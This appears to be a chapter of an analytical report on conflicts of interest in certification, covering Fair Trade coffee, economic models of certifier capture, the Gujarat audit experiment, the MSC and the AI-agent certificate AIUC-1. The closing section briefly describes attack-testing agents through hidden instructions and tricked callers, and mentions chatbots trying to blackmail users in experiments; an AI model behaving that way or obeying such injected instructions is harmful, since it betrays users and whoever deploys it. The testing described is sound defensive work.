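Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, tested the first point in 26 shops of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. In each shop, the bins from which customers scooped two popular coffees carried a Fair Trade label for four weeks and, for another four weeks, a label of the same size and colour that showed only the supplier's brand. Half the shops started with the Fair Trade label and half with the other. Comparing each shop with itself ruled out neighbourhood wealth as an explanation for the result, and the dummy label ruled out the possibility that any eye-catching label would have had the same effect.

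Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label. Support had been much stronger in surveys. In 2006, more than half of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least a dollar a pound extra. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, raising the price of both coffees by $1 and putting up a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade.

The result depended on the coffee. Sales of the French roast stayed about the same when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99, although the estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from a 13% fall to an 18% rise. Judging by earlier promotions, an increase of that size would normally have cut sales by about a third. Sales of the cheaper blend fell by 30% when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99. Many of its buyers seem to have switched to a Colombian coffee that still cost $10.99.

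The farmers' premium was 10 cents a pound at the time, less than 1% of the price of the French roast, so a shop does not need to charge a dollar more to cover it. Many American retailers charged no more for Fair Trade coffee than for similar coffee. On these figures, a retailer could pay the premium itself and still earn more overall from the extra sales. That gives it a commercial reason to keep the label, unless a cheaper label of its own would work as well. Hainmueller and colleagues compared Fair Trade with a meaningless label, so their result does not show how Fair Trade would fare against another ethical label.

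### Why extra sales may not raise farmers' incomes

A certified cooperative may sell all its coffee on Fair Trade terms, but nobody has to buy it. The Guatemalan association's coffee was all certified, yet it sold only 28% as Fair Trade in its best year, and as little as 13% during the coffee crisis, when the minimum price mattered most. It sold the rest to ordinary buyers at the market price, although the cooperatives had met the same criteria for all of it.

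De Janvry and colleagues argue that this follows from letting any eligible cooperative join. They estimate that certification costs 3 cents a pound. If Fair Trade buyers pay 10 cents above the market price, a cooperative that sells half its coffee as Fair Trade gains an average of 5 cents on each certified pound, or 2 cents after costs. That gain attracts other cooperatives, and the same Fair Trade sales are spread over more coffee until each cooperative sells only 30% at the higher price. The average gain is then 3 cents, which just covers the cost of certification.

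If a company like Starbucks doubles the demand, the share of certified coffee sold as Fair Trade rises from 30% to 60%, and certified farmers do well for a while. Then more cooperatives join and the share falls back to 30%. Twice as much coffee is certified and the inspectors have twice as much work, but no farmer is better off than before. Supply could easily expand this way, because small farmers who could meet the criteria were able to grow about seven times as much coffee as the Fair Trade market bought. The certifiers had little reason to stop it, since they earned a fee for each certification. The Marine Stewardship Council, which labels seafood, has also drawn criticism for this arrangement.

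The association's records allow the gain to be measured fairly precisely. The association sometimes sold part of a delivery as Fair Trade and part to ordinary buyers in the same month. Both parts were the same coffee, so quality could not explain a difference in price. In 2001 the Fair Trade part sold for over 60 cents a pound more. From 2006 to 2008, when market prices were high, the difference was usually less than 10 cents.

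De Janvry and colleagues then worked out what the association would have received under two other conditions. The figures are in cents per pound, before certification costs.

| The association's coffee, 1997–2009 | Average price | Typical variation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| No Fair Trade certification | 110.7 | 32.4 |
| What actually happened | 115.0 | 32.0 |
| All certified coffee sold on Fair Trade terms | 135.4 | 14.3 |

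The cooperatives got a price 4% higher than they would have without certification, and it swung about as much as the market price did. After certification costs, the average gain was 2.5 cents a pound, worth $20 to $50 a year to a typical Guatemalan grower. Between 2005 and 2009 the cooperatives lost 1.2 cents a pound by taking part. The last row, where prices would have been 22% higher than without certification and far steadier, is close to what a shopper might imagine the label does.

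A cooperative may reasonably pay for certification at a loss in good years, as a form of insurance, to have access to the minimum price in the next crisis. That protection had some value in the worst years, when the scheme added an average of 10.4 cents, or 17%, to the market price of 61 cents across all the coffee the association sold. Producers did not yet have to pay for inspections at that time.

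One of the paper's arguments for its theory is weaker than it looks. When the minimum price did not matter, the association sold about 32% of its coffee as Fair Trade, close to the 30% that the theory predicts from a cost of 3 cents and a premium of 10 cents. But the premium was only 5 cents until June 2007, which makes the predicted share 60%. The low share is well established, but it is less certain that free entry drives the gain all the way to zero.

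### Who gained in Costa Rica

In *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification*, Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn (2022) followed 329 coffee mills across Costa Rica from 1999 to 2014. They compared each mill with itself over time and used the fact that certification is worth more when the market price is far below the guaranteed one. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified mills could mislead, because cooperatives told the researchers that some producers turned to Fair Trade only when they had trouble selling their coffee.

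Certified mills earned higher prices and more revenue when the minimum price was above the market price, and they were less likely to close. But a certified mill's average price rose by only 0.11 cents for every cent that the Fair Trade price exceeded the market price. This suggests that the mills sold about 11% of their eligible coffee as Fair Trade, an even smaller share than in Guatemala, though the Costa Rican records do not separate Fair Trade sales from others.

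Dragusanu and colleagues also used household surveys from 2001 to 2009 to see who received the money. They compared incomes in districts where certified mills handled different shares of coffee exports. The table shows the effect of going from no certified exports to the average share.

| Group | Share of people working in coffee | Change in income |
|---|---|---|
| Farm owners and other skilled growers | 33% | +2.2% |
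| Pickers and other unskilled workers | 61% | No significant change |
| Intermediaries who transport, store and sell coffee | 6% | −2.6% |

These averages cover everyone in each group, including owners who sold to uncertified mills, so the gain for certified farmers was probably larger. Intermediaries earned about 40% more than farm owners, and their losses accounted for roughly a tenth of the owners' gains. Fair Trade therefore narrowed the income gap between owners and intermediaries, but it did not help the pickers, who were the poorest and largest group. School enrolment did not improve either, even though Costa Rican cooperatives often spend the premium on schools and scholarships.

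The result for pickers reflects weak criteria, without any obvious capture. The scheme's founders wrote the price rule for small farmers who owned land, and it worked roughly as written. The rule was never likely to help the poorest people on a coffee farm, even if shoppers think that Fair Trade coffee does.

### The American body leaves

On September 15, 2011, Fairtrade International and its American member, by then called Fair Trade USA, announced that they would separate at the end of the year. Several disagreements contributed, but the most important was Fair Trade USA's decision to certify coffee plantations, according to the Center for Global Development (2011). Green America's *What is Fair Trade?* reported that Fair Trade USA also cited the money it had been sending to the international body. The departure was a serious loss for Fairtrade International because Americans bought about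 $1.4 billion of Fair Trade products in 2011, roughly a fifth of global sales.

Fair Trade USA said it wanted to double its impact by 2015. In a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished as *Fair Trade USA*, it argued that the old rules were inconsistent because they allowed banana and tea plantations but not coffee plantations. The Costa Rican results support this argument more than its critics allowed, since a scheme limited to farm owners had not measurably helped pickers. But certifying the pickers' employers might not have helped them either. The plantation rules required at least the local minimum wage, and a study in Ethiopia and Uganda that Dragusanu and colleagues cite found no evidence that workers earned more under Fair Trade.

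The Guatemalan figures support the case against certifying plantations. Cooperatives were already failing to sell most of their certified coffee as Fair Trade, and certified plantations would compete with them for the same customers. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, which had founded Fair Trade USA, publicly opposed the departure. In a statement, it described Fair Trade as a producer-led movement to help family farmers.

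Both sides understood how much depended on a few buyers. In May 2012 Equal Exchange, the oldest American Fair Trade coffee company, paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to the head of Green Mountain, by then the world's largest buyer of certified coffee. Equal Exchange used it to ask Green Mountain to withdraw its support from Fair Trade USA, according to The Nation's *The Brawl Over Fair Trade Coffee*. Campaigners had once tried to push a large company into the scheme, and they were now asking one to choose between two versions of it.

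### Half the votes for producers

Fairtrade International, by contrast, gave producers more power. Producers had held only three of the 22 votes at its annual meeting, according to Global Coffee Report's *Farmers to have equal say in Fairtrade* (2013). Fairtrade International (2013) announced that they had half the votes for the first time at the General Assembly of June 12, 2013. The organisation had already listed the decision among its highlights for 2011–2012, Organic-Market.info reported.

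Fairtrade exists to benefit producers and also sets rules for the companies that buy from them, so giving producers half the votes is easier to defend than giving merchants half the votes on the council that runs PCI DSS would be. That council exists to check merchants, so banks would have reason to suspect capture. Producers' votes made it harder for national labelling bodies to give up producers' interests to keep a large customer, but they did not necessarily give much influence to an individual farmer, who is several steps removed from the assembly. *Fairtrade governance and producer voices* credits the organisation with a real commitment to producer participation but notes that little is known about the effects on individual farmers.

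### Companies with schemes of their own

Producers can vote on Fairtrade's rules but cannot make a company use its label. According to the Carnegie Council, Starbucks developed its own environmental, social and economic criteria for suppliers, called C.A.F.E. Practices, and presented them as part of an "integrated" approach to fair trade. Starbucks could therefore buy most of its coffee outside Fairtrade and still tell customers that it treated farmers responsibly.

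Two companies later moved well-known products out of Fairtrade certification. In November 2016 Mondelez, the owner of Cadbury, said it would bring Cadbury chocolate in Britain under its own programme, Cocoa Life. Fairtrade remained a partner and helped monitor the programme, but no longer certified the bars. In 2017 the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, then the world's largest retailer of Fairtrade products, began to sell its own-brand tea as "Fairly Traded" instead. Tea growers would still receive a premium, but they would have to submit their plans for spending it to a body that Sainsbury's had set up. African producers objected that they were losing control of their money.

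Fairtrade accepted a smaller role at Mondelez and refused to endorse Sainsbury's scheme. In both cases the company came to own the scheme and could change the criteria without asking the farmers. Sainsbury's had the kind of consumer brand that van der Ven associates with credible labels, but it evidently thought its own name would be enough to reassure shoppers.

A public buyer can make it harder for companies to leave a label. The Dutch province of Groningen required its coffee suppliers to meet Max Havelaar's criteria, including the minimum price and the premium. Douwe Egberts, a large Dutch coffee company with its own ethical criteria, objected, but the province won in court, according to *Max Havelaar Foundation*, an online encyclopedia article. A province buys very little of the world's coffee, so the case mattered mainly because it allowed other governments to do the same.

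### Fairtrade in 2026

Producers still hold half the votes in the General Assembly and national Fairtrade organisations hold the other half, according to Fairtrade International's *How we are governed*. The assembly meets once a year, approves the accounts and elects the supervisory board. Coffee was still the largest Fairtrade product in 2016, when the scheme had more than 1.6 million certified farmers and workers in 73 countries.

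The coffee market has changed more than the organisation. Over 25 years, prices have gone "from crisis to record highs", a phrase from the title of a review by the Centre for Development and Environment at the University of Bern. Fairtrade raised its minimum for washed Arabica beans to $1.80 a pound in 2023, but the market price passed $4 in early 2025. At such prices the minimum has no immediate effect, and a cooperative's only direct gain is the premium, which has been 20 cents a pound since 2011. If certification still cost 3 cents a pound, a cooperative would have to sell 15% of its certified coffee on Fair Trade terms to break even, whereas the Costa Rican mills had sold about 11%.

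## What studies show about certifiers that depend on those they certify

Most certifiers get their income from the companies they check. SOC 2 auditors and PCI DSS scanning vendors are paid by clients who can switch to a competitor, and Fairtrade loses income when a large company drops its label. Economists have worked out when a certifier in this position has reason to stay honest, and which certifier a seller will choose. Other researchers have measured what happens in practice, including in an experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors.

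### When honesty pays

Strausz (2005), in *Honest certification and the threat of capture*, models a certifier that can sell a false certificate. Buyers discover the truth once they use the product, and they never trust that certifier again. The certifier therefore stays honest only if

today's bribe ≤ the present value of all future profits from honest certification.

In the model, product quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay whatever they believe the quality to be. Suppose a certificate costs 0.3. Sellers of products with quality below 0.6 do not buy one, so buyers pay 0.3, the average quality in that group, for an uncertified product. A false top grade would let the seller of a worthless product get 1 instead of 0.3, so the seller would pay a bribe of up to 0.7. If an inspection costs the certifier 0.1, it earns 0.2 on each honest certificate. Only 40% of sellers buy one,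 so the certifier's profit averages 0.08 per seller, and a bribe of 0.7 is almost nine times that.

The bribe can be additional work instead of cash. Strausz mentions the allegation that Arthur Andersen received other lucrative work in return for approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron.

A new body has less future profit to lose than an established one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new body does five audits a year at a profit of $10,000 each and has a 50% chance of surviving each year. Its expected future profits are $50,000 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …), or $50,000. An established body that does 50 audits a year at the same profit per audit, with a 90% chance of surviving each year, can expect $4.5 million. A client that offers $100,000 of extra work for a favourable result should tempt the new body but not the established one.

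Strausz concludes that honesty has economies of scale, because a certifier can take only one bribe at a time but a scandal costs it the future fees of all its clients. This also explains why sellers might pay an outsider to vouch for them instead of building their own reputations. If inspections cost nothing and a bribe is worth its full value to the certifier, an outside certifier has an advantage in the model only when there are at least three sellers. Competition between certifiers makes honesty harder, because each has fewer future clients to lose.

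The model also implies that low fees make bribes more tempting to a certifier. A higher fee raises the certifier's profit on each job and lowers the largest bribe a bad seller would offer, so an honest certifier may have to charge even more than an ordinary monopolist would. This is a problem for a new scheme that waives its fees to attract anchor adopters. But because honesty depends on future profits, a discount for the first few clients does less harm than a permanently low price.

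Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier can reduce the threat of capture by revealing less precise information, although this may lower its profits. For example, a company can't buy an undeserved top grade if the scheme doesn't have one.

The basic version of the model is too optimistic about schemes with anchor adopters because it assumes each seller comes only once, so no client can threaten to take away future business. Suppose instead that an anchor brings in 40% of a certifier's expected profits and will leave if it fails its audit. An honest certifier that fails the anchor keeps the other 60%. A dishonest one that passes it loses everything if buyers find out, so with a 25% chance of discovery it can expect to keep 75%. In this simple extension, cheating is more profitable whenever the anchor's share of profits is larger than the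 chance of discovery. That chance may be low for a security certificate, since a buyer that never suffers a breach may never learn that the audit was poor.

### Choosing a lenient certifier

Nobody takes bribes in the model by Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*. Certifiers differ openly in how much weight they give to sellers' interests, and a seller chooses among them. A lenient certifier is more likely to approve the product, but its approval is less convincing. The seller therefore picks the most lenient certifier that buyers will still believe, which means one for which

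what buyers already think of the product + the seller's concessions + the hidden quality that approval implies ≥ 0.

Zero stands for the value of the buyer's next best option. A concession is anything that makes the product more attractive at the seller's expense, such as a promise to license a patent for free.

As an invented example, suppose a product's hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and +10. If a certifier approves everything above −8, the average hidden quality of approved products is +1, which is just enough to persuade buyers who start with a slight doubt, worth −1.

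| What buyers think beforehand | Lowest hidden quality the certifier can approve | Share of products approved |
|---|---|---|
| Slight doubt (−1) | −8 | 90% |
| Strong doubt (−6) | +2 | 40% |
| Strong doubt (−6), with a concession worth 2 | −2 | 60% |

So a well-regarded seller can use a certifier that approves nine products out of ten, whereas an unknown one needs a much stricter certifier or has to offer more. This is a problem for a new body that wants famous first clients, because they have the least need for strict criteria. If the body loosens its criteria to suit them, its certificate will be of little use to unknown sellers that come later.

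A new body may still have some power if it is the only one in its field. Lerner and Tirole found in an earlier version of their paper that a seller must make more concessions than it would like when it has few certifiers to choose from. That power shrinks when a rival opens, as LEED's did with Green Globes. The model assumes that buyers know how strict each certifier is, but a new body has no record to show them. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) adds that a body can certify effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests, so buyers need some way to see that it does.

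*The rules of standard-setting organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2007) is the one substantial test of Lerner and Tirole's prediction. It covers bodies that set technical standards, mostly for computing, electronics and telecommunications. Companies want these bodies to adopt their technology, much as a seller wants a certificate. If the model is right, bodies that favour such companies attract the strongest technologies, and so should demand few concessions from the companies.

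Chiao and colleagues collected the rules of nearly 60 bodies as they stood in October 2002. They scored each body from 0 to 4 for friendliness to the companies that propose technology. A body earned points for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, using majority votes and dating from after 1995. Bodies that made companies license their patents for free, or on similarly demanding terms, had an average score of 0.6, compared with 1.6 for the others. Those with a binding process for settling disputes averaged 0.4, also compared with 1.6 for the others. Across all the bodies, the correlation between friendliness and the concessions required of companies was −0.53. The correlation was stronger in fields with many competing bodies, as the theory predicts.

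The evidence is suggestive but limited. Only about 9% of the bodies (five or six organisations) had a binding process for disputes. The sample came from published lists and referrals, and it left out bodies that had already failed. A founding date is also an indirect measure of how friendly a body is to the companies it certifies. Most importantly, the study compares rulebooks and does not track how companies choose between bodies or show that the friendlier ones approved worse technology.

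### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how often auditors misreport when they depend on the firms they audit, then changed the auditors' incentives. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator.

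The rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their licence every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

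The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, that fell under the rule. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, so the plant paid nothing.
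- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 an audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants still under the old system. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found 59% over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

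| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors choosing to join the new system can't explain the change.

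About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The difference was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

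The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Accurate audits reduced pollution almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator was far more likely to act on extreme readings. When it found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

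The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, re-checks and bonuses as a package because there were too few plants to try each one alone, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Weaker evidence suggests that the bonuses mattered, because reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when the bonuses began. But they began everywhere at the same time, so another change that year could have caused the jump. There are also signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a surprise re-check there.

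Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the scheme depends on the others. Without re-checks, an auditor could accept the higher pay and still take a bribe. Re-checks would do little if plants could keep hiring auditors known for leniency. Random assignment would not help if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. This reasoning is sound, but the experiment is not evidence for a scheme that copies only one or two of the parts.

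The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. It also relied on a legal duty for plants to be audited even if they disliked their assigned auditor, whereas a company can leave a voluntary scheme it dislikes.

### Inspectors who return to the same factory

Western clothing and electronics brands often require audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when a team member had visited the factory before, and more when the team had more training. All-male teams reported fewer violations than mixed ones.

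Nobody re-checked the factories, so unlike the Gujarat experiment, the study cannot show directly which auditors were right. But a factory's working conditions do not depend on who inspects it, so at least some of the reports must have been inaccurate. The result for returning auditors suggests that familiarity can make an auditor lenient even without a bribe. It is also in tension with the economies of scale in Strausz's model, since the repeat business that gives a certifier a reason to stay honest may also bring its staff closer to the clients.

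### Responsible Care: a programme without auditors

American chemical companies went further and at first used no outside assessors. A leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. In 1989 its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Large companies such as DuPont had the most to gain if the industry's reputation recovered, so they resembled anchor adopters.

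Under the codes, members had to work on reducing their waste, but not by any set amount. Members assessed themselves and sent the results to the association, whose board consisted of chemical executives. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for poor performance.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the government, weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. When the programme began, its members polluted more than comparable companies outside it.

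Members did not improve faster after joining. In one analysis they improved more slowly than non-members, but in another, which compared each company with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore caution against concluding that the programme made companies worse, though they are more confident that it did not speed up their progress. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large improvements that the programme had not caused.

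Members may look dirtier in this comparison partly because they reported their emissions more carefully than other companies. The emissions data also leave out accidents and worker safety, which the codes covered. Still, one would expect this pattern if a badge with no outside check is more attractive to companies that need its protection than to those that deserve it.

King and Lenox suggested that such programmes need informed outsiders who can penalise members. The industry later moved in that direction. In 2002 it told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve the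 programme.

### The Marine Stewardship Council

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which puts a blue label on seafood from fisheries it considers sustainable, is the clearest case of a scheme that owes its existence to a founding partner. Unilever, then one of the world's largest buyers of frozen fish, and the conservation group WWF announced plans for the council in 1996 and set it up the next year, with assessors from the beginning. Unilever promised to buy all its fish from sustainable sources by 2005.

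This pledge made Unilever an anchor buyer as well as a founding partner, and it gave fisheries a reason to seek certification before any shopper knew the label. WWF brought a reputation for conservation that a food company could not supply. Unilever got an answer to campaigners and the prospect of a steady supply of fish after years of collapses, such as that of cod off eastern Canada. It missed its 2005 target, partly because too few fisheries were certified by then.

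The council became independent of both founders in 1999, so neither controlled it when it certified its first fisheries in 2000. But Unilever remained an important customer and had a public deadline, so it still needed large fisheries to pass. One of the early fisheries certified was New Zealand hoki, which Unilever bought. The conservation group Forest and Bird objected to that certification in 2001.

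The fishery chooses and pays the certifier, much as a company does for a SOC 2 report. The council writes the standard and earns money when companies use the label on their products, so its income grows with the amount of certified fish. A fishery with some weak scores can still pass on condition that it improves, normally within five years. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can lodge a formal objection. An independent adjudicator then considers whether the certifier's judgement was reasonable, but does not reassess the fishery.

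Christian and colleagues (2013), in *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications*, counted 19 objections, only one of which had kept a fishery from being certified. They concluded that the Council's criteria were too lenient and left certifiers too much discretion. If they are right, weak criteria make lenient judgements easy to defend, because an adjudicator who asks only whether a judgement was reasonable will uphold most judgements under a loosely worded rule.

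The number alone doesn't prove it, because fisheries usually go through a confidential pre-assessment, and the worst can drop out before anyone can object. Gutiérrez and Agnew (2013), who worked for the council, replied in *MSC objections process improves fishery certification assessments* that objections lead to better assessments even when the fishery still passes. That is plausible, but it doesn't address the complaint that the threshold is too low.

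The health of the certified fish stocks is a better defence of the council. *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (Gutiérrez et al., 2012) compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones. Stocks were above the level that gives the largest sustainable catch in 74% of the certified fisheries and 44% of the others. Several of the paper's authors worked for the council. Healthy fisheries pass more easily, so the comparison does not show that certification made fish more plentiful, but the label can still help shoppers who only want to avoid overfished species. It is less informative about dolphins and seabirds caught by accident, or about damage to the seabed, which also concerned objectors.

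Independence from its founders removed one source of pressure, but the council still depended on certifying a large volume of fish. Supermarkets that promise to sell only certified fish need a large enough supply, as Unilever did.

### Remedies and what they cost

Pooled payment has the best evidence behind it, provided it is combined with the other parts of the Gujarat system. Clients would pay the scheme owner, who would pay assessors a flat fee high enough to cover a proper audit. In Gujarat the fee was nearly twice the going rate. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost of the reform at about $1,300 a plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, although they call both figures tentative. Pooling does not make the scheme owner any less dependent on its clients. If the owner needs an anchor's fees to survive, it may pressure assessors in the anchor's place.

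When a third party assigns the assessor, the client can't shop for a lenient one. The third party must have no interest in quick passes, which rules out middlemen like the one in the Delve affair. The main drawback is that a new assessor has to learn a complicated company from scratch. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this matters, but the factory audits give a reason not to let them run indefinitely. Sellers may also refuse to join a scheme that assigns assessors if a rival scheme lets them choose. An anchor adopter that buys from them could help by accepting only certificates from assigned assessors.

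Re-checks cost a small scheme more per client than a large one, because it must re-check a larger share of its clients to be as likely to catch a false certificate. Suppose a fifth of all certificates are false, and a scheme re-checks a fifth of its clients and never misses a false certificate among them. With 50 clients, the ten re-checks have a 92% chance of finding at least one of the ten false certificates. With five clients, the single re-check has a 20% chance of finding the one false certificate. A new body would have to re-check nearly all its clients to get the same protection, at the time when it has the least money, so a donor might do more good by paying for re-checks than by subsidising certificates.

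Founder seats that expire on a fixed date would limit a founding partner's influence over the criteria, though the evidence for this is weaker. The MSC's history shows that a scheme can continue after its founders no longer control it, but no study here compares schemes whose founders left with those whose founders stayed. A founder may also contribute less money or expertise if it knows it will lose its seat. The seat should expire before the first major revision of the criteria, and the founder should not be able to extend it. Even then, a founder that remains the largest customer keeps much of its influence.

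Publishing refusals would help with a weakness in both economic models, which assume that buyers can tell how strict or honest a certifier is. A body that reports how many applicants failed, and on which requirements, gives buyers some evidence of this before any scandal. But a famous company has more to lose from a public failure than an unknown one, so the anchors a new body most wants may stay away or insist on a private trial audit first. Publishing totals without names is a reasonable compromise for a large scheme, but in a scheme with four applicants, others in the industry may be able to guess who failed.

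## AIUC-1: a certificate for AI agents from a company that also sells insurance

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents issued by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC writes the requirements and tests each agent by attacking it. It also arranges insurance to cover losses that companies' agents cause. Its founders argue that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they will earn less if certified agents fail. This remedy differs from the one that worked in Gujarat, which stopped plants from choosing or paying their auditors.

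AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding led by Nat Friedman, who had run GitHub when it introduced an AI coding assistant. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that customers were wary of the assistant because of intellectual property risks, and that Friedman had been looking for an AI insurance start-up for a couple of years. By September 2026 AIUC had raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

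### What the certificate covers

Suppose the company that makes the hospital's dictation program adds an agent that books patients' follow-up appointments. A SOC 2 report may describe how the company controls its staff's access to data, but it doesn't have to address whether a caller could trick the agent into reading out another patient's appointments. AIUC-1 is meant to cover such risks, and it applies to a particular product rather than the whole company.

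Adversis' *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, an unofficial index of the standard, marks each requirement as mandatory or optional. Mindgard, which sells tools for testing AI, describes the standard's six areas in its guide *AIUC-1 Explained*.

| Area | A failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | The agent leaks customers' records |
| Security | An attacker's hidden instructions make the agent misuse its tools |
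| Safety | The agent takes an action that causes injury or financial loss |
| Reliability | The agent invents an answer and the business acts on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace which agent did what |
| Society | Automated decisions treat some groups unfairly |

Some requirements call for technical safeguards, such as a filter that checks whether an agent's answers are based on its source documents. Others call for policies, such as a plan for handling incidents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the SOC 2 critic Lenny Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy controls in the safety and society areas. Mindgard says the safety area requires attack tests. Both can be right if only some safety requirements demand a test, so a buyer has to check whether the requirement behind each result is one of them.

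Zeltser points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The seller also decides which tools and data the assessment includes. The dictation company could get its booking agent certified with access only to a calendar, then connect it to medical records. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered. SOC 2 has the same weakness, but an agent's behaviour can change much more than a payroll system's when its maker replaces the underlying model.

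AIUC updates the standard every quarter. In January 2026 it changed dozens of requirements and added many controls for agents that speak, according to Mindgard. Frequent updates suit a technology that changes this fast, and LEED's seven-year wait for a minimum energy score is a good reason to make them. But two certificates issued six months apart may be based on different requirements.

### The attack tests

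AIUC bases its tests on a database of things that have gone wrong with AI. Kvist described the process in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC. The database includes Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy, and research such as experiments in which chatbots tried to blackmail their users. From these cases AIUC lists harms and ways to attack an agent, then tries to make the agent cause the harms. It tests in several rounds, and the company seeking certification can fix problems between them. The certificate lasts a year, and its holder must undergo new technical tests every quarter.

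Published counts of the test scenarios differ. Schellman (2026), an American audit firm, refers to "thousands". Mindgard gives more than 5,000, while UiPath, which sells office automation software, gives more than 2,000, according to the online wiki entry *AIUC-1*. The figures probably cover different things. Mindgard explains that the 5,000 scenarios are a library covering several categories of attack, with many variants of the same attack, such as one trick in several languages. An agent without voice features would not need the voice scenarios, so 2,000 is plausible for one company's agent.

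The number of scenarios matters less than their variety. Suppose the booking agent resists all 5,000 attacks. If these were a random sample of the attacks it will face, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.06% of future attacks will succeed. But suppose the 5,000 are variants of only 50 techniques, and an agent that resists one variant of a technique usually resists them all. The hospital would then have closer to 50 results than 5,000, and could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of future attacks will succeed.

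Real attackers also adapt. The podcast's host raised a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in which human testers, free to change their methods, defeated every defence they tried. He asked Kvist how AIUC knows when to stop testing. Kvist replied that there was no neat answer and that the market would guide the decision, through how much assurance people want and will pay for. Much of security testing does work this way. But the sellers pay for these tests, and they may want less assurance than the hospital does.

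### Who does each step

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with advice from companies and academics |
| Approving assessors | AIUC |
| Choosing the assessor | The company seeking the certificate |
| Attacking the agent | AIUC |
| Collecting evidence on other controls and writing the report | The assessor |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Designing and pricing the insurance | AIUC |
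| Paying insurance claims | An established insurer |

Mindgard says the assessor runs the attack tests, but Schellman, the first assessor, says AIUC carries out the technical evaluations. The assessor's work varies with the requirement. Sensiba, an American accounting firm, describes reviewing code, configuration and logs. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI, the British standards body, describes auditing governance, policies and operational controls.

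AIUC approves assessors to collect evidence for its own certificate, so this approval is not accreditation in the usual sense, although the firms use that word. Because AIUC can presumably withdraw its approval, an assessor that wants more AIUC-1 work has to satisfy both the client and AIUC.

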